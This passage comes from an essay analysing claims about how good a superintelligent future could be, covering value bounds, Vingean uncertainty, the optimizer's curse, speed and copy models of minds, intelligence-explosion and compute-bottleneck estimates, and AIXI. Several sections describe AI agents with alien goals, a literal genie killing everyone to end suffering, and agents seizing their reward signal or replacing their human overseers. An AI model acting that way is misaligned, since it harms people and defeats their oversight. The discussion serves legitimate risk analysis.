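The result is still weaker than most people would take the conditional claim to be, because it bounds the expected value and doesn't guarantee the outcome. Suppose d is certain to be worth 100, and the agent can instead take a gamble with an even chance of 220 or zero. The gamble is worth 110 on average, so the agent takes it, and half the time the outcome is worth zero. All three premises hold, yet the outcome in those cases is far worse than d. The accurate claim is that a positive explosion has an expected value of at least V(d), provided the other premises are true.

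To share our values, the agent also has to agree with us about which risks are worth taking, not just about how to rank outcomes. Suppose we value three outcomes at 110, 100 and zero, while the agent values them at 300, 100 and zero. We and the agent rank them in the same order. But if the agent can choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the other two, it will gamble, because the gamble is worth 150 to it. The gamble is worth only 55 to us, so we would prefer the middle outcome.

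### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

It may seem odd to claim to know how good a choice will be without knowing what the choice is. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had a similar problem when he tried to write about a mind much more intelligent than his own. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

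Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment that Yudkowsky helped to write, says that we can't predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, but we can still know something about it. The simplest illustration in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is a friend driving you to the airport in a foreign city. You can predict that you will end up at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

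His main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, because anyone who could do that could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. But they knew that it searched for winning moves and was good at finding them, so they could predict the result of a game much better than the moves that led to it.

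A thought experiment in the Arbital entry makes this more precise. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a spectator estimates the probability of every move it might make. Another player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities. The spectator assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves on any single turn, but she should expect Deep Blue to do far better over a whole game. If she knows so little about chess that she gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, RandomBlue is moving pieces at random, and almost anyone could beat it.

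She should also react differently to a surprising move depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, the move probably has an advantage she missed, so she should become more confident that Deep Blue will win. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it is probably a bad move chosen by chance, so she should become less confident that RandomBlue will win. She can be in this position only because she can't calculate everything that follows from each move. If she could, her beliefs about the moves would already determine her beliefs about the result.

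Muehlhauser's world is like the spectator's suggestion for the next move. If an agent with our values and better judgement rejects that world, the agent has probably found something better or noticed a flaw. Muehlhauser can therefore treat his examples as a minimum while expecting the real outcome to look nothing like them.

This reassurance depends on knowing what the agent is trying to do. In one variant of chess, the aim is to lose all your pieces. A strong program for that game makes moves that would be terrible blunders in ordinary chess. A spectator who assumed the program was playing ordinary chess might go on believing that its moves were brilliant in some hidden way until it had almost no pieces left.

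### How good the agent's judgement must be

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives an exact way to say that an agent's judgement is at least as good as ours. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if, judged by its own preferences and given its options, its strategy is always at least as good as the best one you can think of. It is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors.

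A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. But if you had good reason to think its estimate would be 10% too high, it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate. Similarly, the prices of heavily traded shares are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

Being well informed about each option isn't enough to make an agent efficient. Suppose d is worth 100, and the agent knows this. It also considers a thousand alternatives worth 80 each. Its estimates of these are right on average but typically off by about 10 in either direction. The highest estimate will probably be about 112, so the agent will give up d for something worth only 80. With a billion alternatives, the highest estimate would be about 140.

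Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it is a serious problem for a bound that relies on choice. Adding options can lead an agent to choose a worse one, even though the best available option is at least as good as before. An epistemically efficient agent would avoid this mistake because it could predict the direction of its error, as we just did, and lower any estimate that was unusually high among many.

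Arbital describes instrumentally efficient agents as unknown outside very limited domains. This still seems right in 2026, since people often spot obvious mistakes by the best AI systems. Companies aren't instrumentally efficient either. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, even though many investors had known for years that he was bad at the job.

One commenter on the entry objects that hardly any argument about superintelligence needs an assumption as strong as efficiency, and a reply concedes that the conclusion often requires less. Muehlhauser's bound also requires less, because the agent only has to avoid giving up d for something worse, not outdo every human at everything. It could keep d as a fallback and depart from it only when the evidence for an alternative was very strong.

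### What happens without shared values

Suppose the agent ranks outcomes by some other standard, W. If it is efficient, it will choose an outcome at least as good as d according to W, but this puts no lower limit on V.

Yudkowsky thinks that a capable agent could have almost any goal, and one of his arguments is that we can describe how to build a very capable agent that cares only about paperclips. One part of it would be very good at predicting how many paperclips each possible action would produce, and another part would carry out whichever action scored highest. The agent would have no reason to change its goal to something humans like better, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

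A goal that sounds humane can also go wrong. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce whatever moral theory you give it, precisely and for ever. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If you tell it to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might rewire people's brains so that they only want to lie on the ground.

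The instruction about suffering is uncomfortably close to the first item in Muehlhauser's utopia. A world full of people who feel no pain and a world with no people both contain no pain, so an agent that cares only about pain has no reason to prefer the one Muehlhauser wants. It may well choose the empty world because that is easier to maintain. The outcome could therefore be dreadful even if the painless utopia is achievable and the agent's judgement is perfect.

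Muehlhauser and Helm offer these cases to prompt intuitions, and they admit that they can't predict exactly what such a machine would do. Their genie is also more literal-minded than today's AI systems, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and usually understand what an instruction is meant to achieve. But the bound requires the agent to want what people want, not just understand it.

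### Giant cheesecakes

Yudkowsky calls inferring what an agent will do from what it can do, without asking whether it has a motive, the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* quotes a 2006 passage in which he imagines someone arguing that more intelligent beings can make larger cheesecakes, that a superintelligence could therefore make cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes.

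An older version of LessWrong's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* page gives two examples where this mistake is easier to make than it is with cheesecakes. One person argues that we shouldn't build an advanced AI because it could wipe out humanity. Another points out that it could develop medicines that save millions of lives. Both assume, without saying so, that the AI would decide to do what it is able to do.

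The best-case claim doesn't involve this fallacy because it isn't a prediction. The conditional claim avoids it by including the motive as a premise. Muehlhauser also includes that premise, but only briefly, when he writes of what people could achieve with superintelligence "on our side". A reader who misses that phrase could easily think he derived the whole utopia from physics.

Optimists may find the missing step harder to supply than pessimists do. Yudkowsky argues that agents with very different goals would still want some of the same things, such as matter and energy, because these are useful for almost any purpose. His example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is an agent that wants to fill space with cheesecakes 200 metres across, which would need plenty of both. If he is right, we can guess that a powerful AI would compete with us for resources even if we don't know its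 final goal, but to predict that it would cure our diseases, we would need to know that it cared about us.

### Reachable from here

Both the best-case claim and the conditional claim require d to be reachable, which is a stronger condition than being consistent with the laws of physics. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann draws part of this distinction in *If and Then* (2007). He calls something physically possible if it doesn't contradict the laws of nature and technically possible if humans can build it. He complains that many promises about nanotechnology assume without examination that the two are the same.

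An outcome can also be technically possible in general and out of reach from where we are. Chess players face this all the time. Pawns never move backwards, so once a player has advanced a pawn, every position with that pawn on its starting square is lost to them for the rest of the game, although such positions are perfectly legal. In the same way, no future technology will give us a world in which everyone who was alive when Muehlhauser published his book in 2013 escapes death, because hundreds of millions of them have already died. (This assumes that nobody can bring them back.)

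If d is unreachable, even an agent with excellent values and judgement can do no better than the best reachable option. How to handle a design that is only probably feasible is a separate problem.

An outcome can even be out of reach because too many agents influence it. Imagine two countries, each with a superintelligent AI that faithfully serves its own citizens. If neither country arms itself, each gets an outcome worth 100. If both do, each gets 40. If only one does, it gets 120 and the other gets 10. Each AI does better by arming its country whatever the other one does, so both countries arm and each gets 40 rather than 100.

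Neither AI has made a mistake or betrayed its citizens. The peaceful outcome was physically possible, but neither could bring it about alone, and they had no way to make an agreement both could trust. Muehlhauser and Helm mention that several AIs might compete for resources for years or decades, with consequences that could be harder to predict than a single AI's. They set the case aside for lack of space. Anyone who uses the conditional claim has to either address this case or assume that somebody is in charge.

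### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann's paper is mostly about a different mistake, which he calls foreshortening the conditional. He thinks that ethicists who write about future technology often begin with a possibility and end by treating it as a fact. They say that if a technology arrives, we will face some problem, and then argue that we must deal with the problem now.

One of Nordmann's examples is very close to Muehlhauser's third one. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Chris Phoenix worked, argued that if molecular manufacturing might be achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance. In another example, Nordmann accepts that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects when this turns into the claim that anyone who now doubts the research, however unlikely it is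 to succeed, is complicit in murder.

He also quotes a Guardian article that predicted memory enhancements and brain implants within 30 years. The article called this anything but far-fetched because it was the most conservative scenario under discussion. But the prediction was conservative only compared with other people's speculations, which doesn't make it a lower bound.

Trends can encourage the same slide. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words with brain signals. Patients managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, a few years later. According to the draft, if progress continued at a similar rate, patients might communicate at roughly the speed of speech by 2020.

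They didn't, though in 2023 researchers at Stanford decoded a paralysed woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute, about 40% of the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann had denied that there was any trend towards speech-like communication. He was thinking of machines that read thoughts, whereas the Stanford device detects attempts to move the mouth, but he still looks too pessimistic about what was possible. The workshop expected it too soon.

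Nordmann's practical worry is that "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and that people waste it on futures that may never come while existing technologies need their attention. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and only then what to do about it. He also doubts that people today are well placed to judge the lives of radically altered humans. This makes V harder to choose but doesn't affect the logic of the bound.

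The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to him in 2008, arguing that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, they would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, ethicists should put their effort where it does the most good, which won't always be on current problems or the most likely future ones. A very unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

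Suppose one problem has a 90% chance of arising, and thinking about it in advance would save 10 units of value. Another has only a 1% chance, but thinking about it would save 10,000. The expected value of thinking ahead is 9 units for the first problem and 100 for the second, so Roache would be right to spend time on the unlikely one. History also offers some support for taking incredible-sounding futures seriously. In 1936 the physicist Leo Szilard assigned a patent on nuclear chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, more than two years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, and his concern now looks justified.

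However, the sum depends heavily on the assumed 1% probability. If the true probability is 0.001%, thinking about the unlikely problem is worth only 0.1 units, and Nordmann's advice is better. A proof that something is possible doesn't help us choose between these numbers, because it is equally compatible with both. Roache is right that a low probability isn't enough reason to ignore something. But her approach requires estimating the probability, and Nordmann is right that people often skip this step.

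His criticism doesn't apply to the best-case claim, which is always conditional, but it does apply when Muehlhauser closes by asking readers to put utopia ahead of present improvements without telling them how likely utopia is.

Later writers have mostly settled somewhere between Nordmann and Roache. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, notes that even critics of speculation, including Nordmann in later work with Arie Rip, accept that ethicists need a controlled form of it. The German philosopher Armin Grunwald allows speculation about future technology as long as those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on, but he considers it a kind of exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

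De Jong proposes that ethicists match their questions to the maturity of the technology. When engineers are close to a working product, ethicists can usefully assess its consequences in detail. When a technology is mainly a hope, they should concentrate on who holds that hope and what values are built into the vision. Muehlhauser's utopia clearly depends on technology that is still mainly a hope, so by de Jong's standard ethicists should ask why an American writer in 2013, invited to imagine anything that physics permits, chose a longer life, cheaper cars and a holiday inside a Hollywood film.

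## Choose a human-like model

One reason to choose such familiar things is that readers can tell whether they would enjoy them. An anthropomorphic model, built from human minds, lives or wants, makes both parts of a value bound easier to defend. Human minds exist, so we already know that a physical object can write a symphony or discover penicillin. People also have practice judging human lives, but they would struggle to say what makes a good day for a mind unlike any on Earth.

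Drexler chose sliding rods over faster electronics for much the same reason. Someone who sets a bound with human minds can likewise expect much better minds to be possible, but doesn't have to describe one.

However, existing people only prove what people can do at normal speed, in bodies that need sleep, and with one mind per brain. If we assume nothing more than that, we only get the world we already have. To show that more is possible, we have to change something about the model and justify that change separately.

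### A mind that runs faster

The simplest change to a human mind is to make it faster. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a human mind that runs a million times faster but is otherwise unchanged. He argues that this is physically possible, partly because the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. A year lasts about 31.5 million seconds, so this mind would experience a year in about 31.5 seconds and a thousand years in less than nine hours.

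In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" to mean a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. This model bounds how much thinking could get done in a given time, and it requires no theory of better kinds of thinking. If a good mathematician could prove a theorem in a thousand years, a sufficiently sped-up copy of her could prove it within a day.

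That assumes she stays sane and interested. No human has thought about anything for a thousand years, so the existence of mathematicians doesn't prove that one could. A cautious designer would restart her from a fresh copy every few subjective decades and have each copy read the last one's notes, much as mathematicians already learn from the written work of earlier generations.

The rest of the world would also seem extremely slow to her. In Bostrom's example, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a dropped teacup take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times human speed, a message sent by cable from London to New York and back, which takes about 60 milliseconds, would seem to take nearly 17 hours.

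### Waiting for experiments

Scientists have to wait for experiments as well as messages. Suppose researchers spend 20% of their time on physical experiments that can't be sped up, and the other 80% thinking. A ten-year project then has eight years of thinking and two years of experiments. At a million times human speed, the thinking takes about four minutes, but the experiments still take two years, so the whole project goes only five times faster.

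In general,

total speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Here w is the share of time spent waiting and k is the factor by which thinking speeds up. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about parallel computers in 1967. However large k becomes, the total speed-up can't exceed 1/w.

| Speed of thought | Total speed-up if 20% is waiting | If 5% is waiting | If 0.1% is waiting |
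|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 17 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.0 | 20 | 999 |

When 20% of the time is spent waiting, nearly all the benefit comes from the first hundredfold increase in speed. Going from a hundredfold to a millionfold increase adds only about 4% to the overall speed.

Faster thinkers might be able to change w. If the two years consist of 24 separate one-month experiments, a laboratory with enough equipment could do them all at once and finish in a month. This doesn't work if researchers need the result of each experiment to design the next. Faster thinkers might also plan so carefully that they need half as many experiments, which would raise the limit from five to ten.

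Yudkowsky's answer is more ambitious. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a box, able to affect the world only through mechanical hands that move a few microns a second. Someone in that position would put all their effort into finding the quickest way to build faster hands. This plausibly describes what such a mind would try to do, but it can't support a lower bound unless faster hands are possible and someone can build them with the slow ones.

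Slow physical work matters for AI research too, because the research needs chips and buildings to house them. Significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five years. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience the factory upgrade as taking about two million years.

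### Many skilled workers

Another way to get more out of human minds is to increase their number. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on separate problems or together on one.

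Amodei lists several things that would limit what they could achieve, including the speed of the physical world, a shortage of data and rules made by humans. He still expects them to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speed-up from minds that might be a hundred times faster than ours. By Amdahl's law, we would expect this if about 9% of the work could not be sped up.

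He is optimistic partly because some delays in biology come from a lack of ideas. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. More good thinkers might have realised this sooner.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate a larger workforce in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if we allow for a tenfold error either way.

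This calculation assumes that an AI with the skills of a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts hours of work rather than discoveries. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

Adding workers generally helps less than making each one faster, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. According to the formula in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and the median values Forethought chose for it, 30 times as many AI researchers would make progress 2.8 times faster, whereas making the existing ones think 30 times faster would make it 5.5 times faster.

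A million copies of one chemist also share the same blind spots, much as fifty designs can rely on the same assumption. If the original would never think of an idea, the copies probably won't either. Real countries have an advantage here because their geniuses disagree with each other.

The model is also weaker when the workers are AI systems rather than copies of people. We know that a human Nobel laureate can debug an experiment and notice an odd result, because such people exist. But an AI can beat the laureate at many things and still fail at something she finds routine. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete in hours or days. Calling such an AI a "genius" describes only its best work, and the existence of human geniuses doesn't guarantee that it can do everything else they can.

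### Digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses a much more human-like model. In *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he imagines whole brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people. They live in virtual surroundings and have human feelings and human rights.

Digital people combine the two previous models of workers because someone could copy them and run them fast. Karnofsky adds that a person could make a temporary copy to deal with a chore, or several copies to try out different choices and report back. Social scientists could also learn much more about what makes people happy by running the same life more than once, which they can rarely do now.

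Digital people are also the best of these models for setting a lower bound on value. A faster thinker in a box may do excellent research without having a pleasant life. Digital people can have friends and hobbies, and whoever designs their surroundings could leave out disease and violence. Muehlhauser already assumes something like this with his backup copies and simulated worlds. Anyone who thinks a healthy human life is good has a reason to think these lives would be good too.

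This reason fails if the simulations have no experiences. Karnofsky thinks a sufficiently accurate copy of a person would be as conscious as the original, but some philosophers disagree. A world of unconscious digital people might be worth nothing, so a cautious bound could keep biological people in the world and treat any value in digital lives as extra.

Control over the surroundings can also make life worse. Karnofsky notes that a dictator who ran the virtual world could make his rule permanent. Robin Hanson describes a less deliberate problem in *The Age of Em* (2016). If anyone can copy a good worker cheaply, he expects competition between the copies to push wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy. The capability bound would be very high, but most of the population would have to work nearly all the time to pay for electricity.

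### The brain as a benchmark for learning

We can also use the brain to set a bound without copying it. By one estimate, a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ computing operations. Forethought, a research non-profit, assumes that training an AI able to automate AI research will take about 10²⁸. If both numbers are right, the brain is proof that learning this good is possible with 10,000 times less computation.

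Forethought uses this gap to estimate how large a software intelligence explosion could be, meaning one in which AI improves its own algorithms while the supply of chips stays the same. It imagines a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The estimate then depends on four quantities:

- **Initial speed-up.** Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The evidence includes a survey of five researchers, whose answers implied about 10, and a simple economic formula that gives 15.
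- **Returns to research, R.** This is how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Room for improvement.** Software can become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches its limits.
- **Benefit of parallel work, p.** This is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of workers doubles. The range is 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3.

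In the simulation, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/R − 1)) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter when R is above 1 and longer when it is below 1. R falls steadily as software approaches its limits. At the median values, the explosion is fairly gentle, with each doubling initially taking about 3% less time than the last.

After running the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges, Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about 20% for at least ten years. The probabilities of the same amounts of progress happening in four months are about 40% and 10%. Forethought considers thirty years of progress in one year very unlikely without a completely new approach to AI.

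The one-year results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Software has recently provided about half of all AI progress, so it would have to improve six times faster than usual to produce three years of progress in one year by itself. About 60% of Forethought's range for the initial speed-up lies above six on the logarithmic scale it uses. Ten years of progress in one year requires a factor of 20, and 17% of the range lies above that. These percentages are almost exactly the probabilities from the full simulation. Over a year, the cases where progress accelerates seem to roughly balance those where it slows down. The feedback matters more over four months, where the initial speed-up alone would give only about a 21% chance of three years of progress.

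The value of R is also largely a matter of judgement. Forethought starts with an estimate of 1.4, based on historical data on computer vision, and raises it to about 4 because AI would become smarter as well as cheaper to run. Forethought then lowers the estimate to 1.2, mostly because researchers would have no new hardware and would have used up the easier improvements.

The human brain is evidence for only part of the estimated room for improvement. Forethought allows for error in the estimates and puts the gap between AI and human learning at a factor of 10² to 10⁶. The remaining factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ comes from ways in which learning could be better than a human's, such as seeing far more data or having better teachers. These are reasonable guesses, but no existing brain demonstrates them.

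Training efficiency and computing power together have recently improved about tenfold a year. At that rate, the brain guarantees only about two years of progress at the bottom of Forethought's range, less than the three years in the headline result. The guarantee may be even weaker, because the 10²⁴ operations don't include the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the structure of a baby's brain. The brain also only shows what neurons can do, and an equally efficient method might not suit computer chips.

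### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the number of AI researchers grows enormously while computing power stays fixed, they may have to wait a long time for machines to run their experiments. This has been the main technical objection to a software intelligence explosion since early 2025.

Researchers at Epoch AI made the objection by comparing AI research with manufacturing, where extra workers are of limited use without extra machines. Economists often describe this with the formula

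Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is labour, K is equipment and Y is output, all starting at 1. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and equipment stays at 1, output can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|), even with infinite labour. When ρ is −1, the calculation is the same as in the waiting example with half the time spent on experiments, and the limit is 2. Epoch used a study of American factories in which ρ was about −0.4. If that value applied to AI research, progress could never be more than about six times faster.

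Tom Davidson gave the main reply in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He says economists' estimates of ρ, which range from −1.2 to −0.15, come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by a factor of about two. He calls using them to predict the effect of a millionfold increase "truly heroic". The workers in those studies also became more numerous but not smarter or faster. And AI researchers can test an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

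Davidson also argues that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest models are useful, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the biggest models grow too. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world can afford has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is a good point, but total compute was growing rapidly throughout, so we don't know what would have happened if compute had stopped growing.

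One commenter on his post pointed out that the formula treats labour and equipment alike. It therefore also implies, implausibly, that a company with today's researchers and a single abacus could never work more than a few times faster, no matter what computers it bought.

Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would hardly matter at first but could matter a great deal later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

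Later in 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on wages, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other.

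They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when two inputs can replace each other fairly easily and 0 when they can't at all. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments the size of the biggest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result reversed because the biggest models grew so quickly that each full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even as compute became cheaper.

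So the same data can support either side. There are also only 27 observations, from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates don't depend on the ratio being a third, but they could be wrong if it changed over the years.

Two reviews in September 2026 left the question open. Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9. If those returns held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and accept that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must keep growing in proportion to the biggest models. If we apply Forethought's assumption that thinking accounts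 for half of research and compute for the other half, their estimates fall to between 0.6 and 0.95. Progress would then slow over time, unless smarter AI compensated.

The other review, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), examines how much each improvement in AI has to help with the next. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. It estimates that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if a one-point gain on the index made research at least 15% more productive. The rough figure for recent models is 9%, though that figure has been rising.

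Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and colleagues, call their own findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute and see which teams make more progress. This would be expensive, so a cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When fast thought sets a lower bound

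In the waiting example, a fivefold speedup is the most that fast thinkers can achieve if *at least* 20% of the work can't be hurried. If we know instead that *at most* 20% can't be hurried, fivefold is roughly the least they can achieve, because they could follow the slow researchers' plan exactly and do only the thinking faster. To set a lower bound, we therefore need an upper limit on the share of the work that can't be hurried, and we can't get that limit from the speed of the mind.

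Such a limit is easy to find in pure mathematics, where experiments mostly need only pencil and paper, and for a past project if somebody recorded how long each part took. It is much harder to find in open-ended research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but expects much smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. Ageing may be an especially hard case, because the most direct way to find out whether a treatment adds thirty years to people's lives is to wait and see, and nobody yet knows how far a quicker test could replace the wait.

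Until somebody settles the argument about compute, we can't put a limit on the waiting in AI research. Fast AI researchers would probably make progress at least somewhat faster than human researchers with the same chips. But the claim that they would make progress ten times faster is a forecast, with all the uncertainty in Forethought's probabilities.

Muehlhauser's bound doesn't depend on dates, so he can accept quite a low limit on speed. Even a fivefold speed-up would fit 500 years of research into a century.

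### An ideal agent

Researchers can also start from a definition of perfect decision-making and leave human minds out of the model entirely. The best-known result is AIXI, which the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and repeats. It chooses each action as follows:

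1. It considers every computer program that might be generating its observations, so that each program represents a possible universe.
2. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program, because simpler explanations are more likely.
3. It discards programs that conflict with what it has observed.
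4. It works out how much reward every possible plan would earn in each remaining universe, averages the results by weight, and takes the first step of the best plan.

No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will produce an answer. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore say that AIXI itself is not a subject for exploratory engineering. They use finite versions, which assume that the environment contains a limited amount of information. These versions may never lead to a useful design, but their mathematical definitions are complete enough for researchers to prove things about them.

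Most of the results they describe are about how such agents could go wrong. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of agent would seize control of their own reward signal, like the rats in 1950s experiments that kept pressing a lever to stimulate their brains and stopped eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace them with something more reliable. But Hibbard found that an agent could avoid seizing its reward signal if it had some prior knowledge of its environment and cared about the state of the world, according to its own internal model, rather than about the signal. Dewey's proposed solution was agents that learn from evidence what people value.

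These results are a different kind of exploratory engineering from Drexler's. They show how a whole class of agents would behave if anyone built them, which helps people spot dangers but doesn't establish that anyone could build an agent with a given level of ability.

AIXI provides an upper limit on ability instead. By definition, no other agent can earn more reward on average across all possible universes, when the universes are weighted as AIXI weights them. It resembles Lloyd's limit on computing, which applies to every computer but doesn't help anyone build a good one. To get a lower bound, somebody would have to show that a feasible machine could come within a certain distance of AIXI's performance.

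Making the calculation finite doesn't achieve this. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are 1,000 bits long. Even if Lloyd's one-kilogram computer tested one program with every operation, it would need around 10²⁵⁰ seconds to test them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

The upper limit also depends on some unrealistic assumptions. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some starting weights can make AIXI behave very badly, for example by making it too pessimistic to try anything new. AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on, whereas a real machine is part of its world and other things can interfere with it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe a proof by Orseau and Ring that, if the environment can alter an agent's memory, a very simple agent that acts at random can sometimes outperform the most intelligent possible deterministic agent.

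Programmers have built a rough approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer and can play Pac-Man. This does set a lower bound on what such agents can do, but the bound is low.

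## Check that the model is feasible

No computer could run AIXI, while ordinary human minds already exist. Most of Muehlhauser's examples lie somewhere between the two.

### What counts as evidence

A working instance is the best evidence that a model is feasible. Pigeons, for example, show that heavier-than-air flight is possible. But an instance only supports claims about things like itself, so pigeons don't prove that a machine can carry 300 people across an ocean.

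A detailed design with margins, such as the three-stage rocket described earlier, is the next best evidence after a working instance. It is weaker because its designer may have left something out.

The weakest evidence that a model is feasible is that no known law forbids it. Laws can together rule something out even if no single law does. People spent more than two thousand years looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. No single rule obviously prevents this, but in 1837 the mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that the rules together make it impossible. Physicists can also be missing a law. In 1850 they knew of no law that would stop a sufficiently powerful engine from pushing something faster than light.

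### Deutsch's principle

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid, if they have the right knowledge. Suppose the laws allowed some change to the world but nobody could ever make it, whatever they knew. That failure would be a regularity that scientists could test and would want to explain. Such a regularity is a law of nature, so the laws would forbid the change after all.

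If Deutsch is right, Muehlhauser's jump from "no law forbids it" to "someone could build it" looks much more reasonable, especially since a superintelligence should be very good at finding knowledge. But Deutsch's principle is about the true laws of nature and everything that follows from them, while Muehlhauser can only say that he knows of no law that forbids his examples. The usual way to find out whether the laws allow something is to work out a design and check it for conflicts with them.

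Getting "the right knowledge" can also be very hard. Anyone who knew the 100-digit code to a safe could open it in a minute, but nobody could find the code by trial and error before the stars burned out. Deutsch could fairly reply that opening the safe *without being told the code* is a different task, and that physics may well forbid it. But then we have to specify the starting point, the time and the resources before we ask what physics forbids, which makes the question about as hard as the engineering.

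So the principle may be true but not help much here. It implies that every idea is either forbidden or achievable, but it doesn't help us tell which ideas are which.

### The factory in *Nanosystems*

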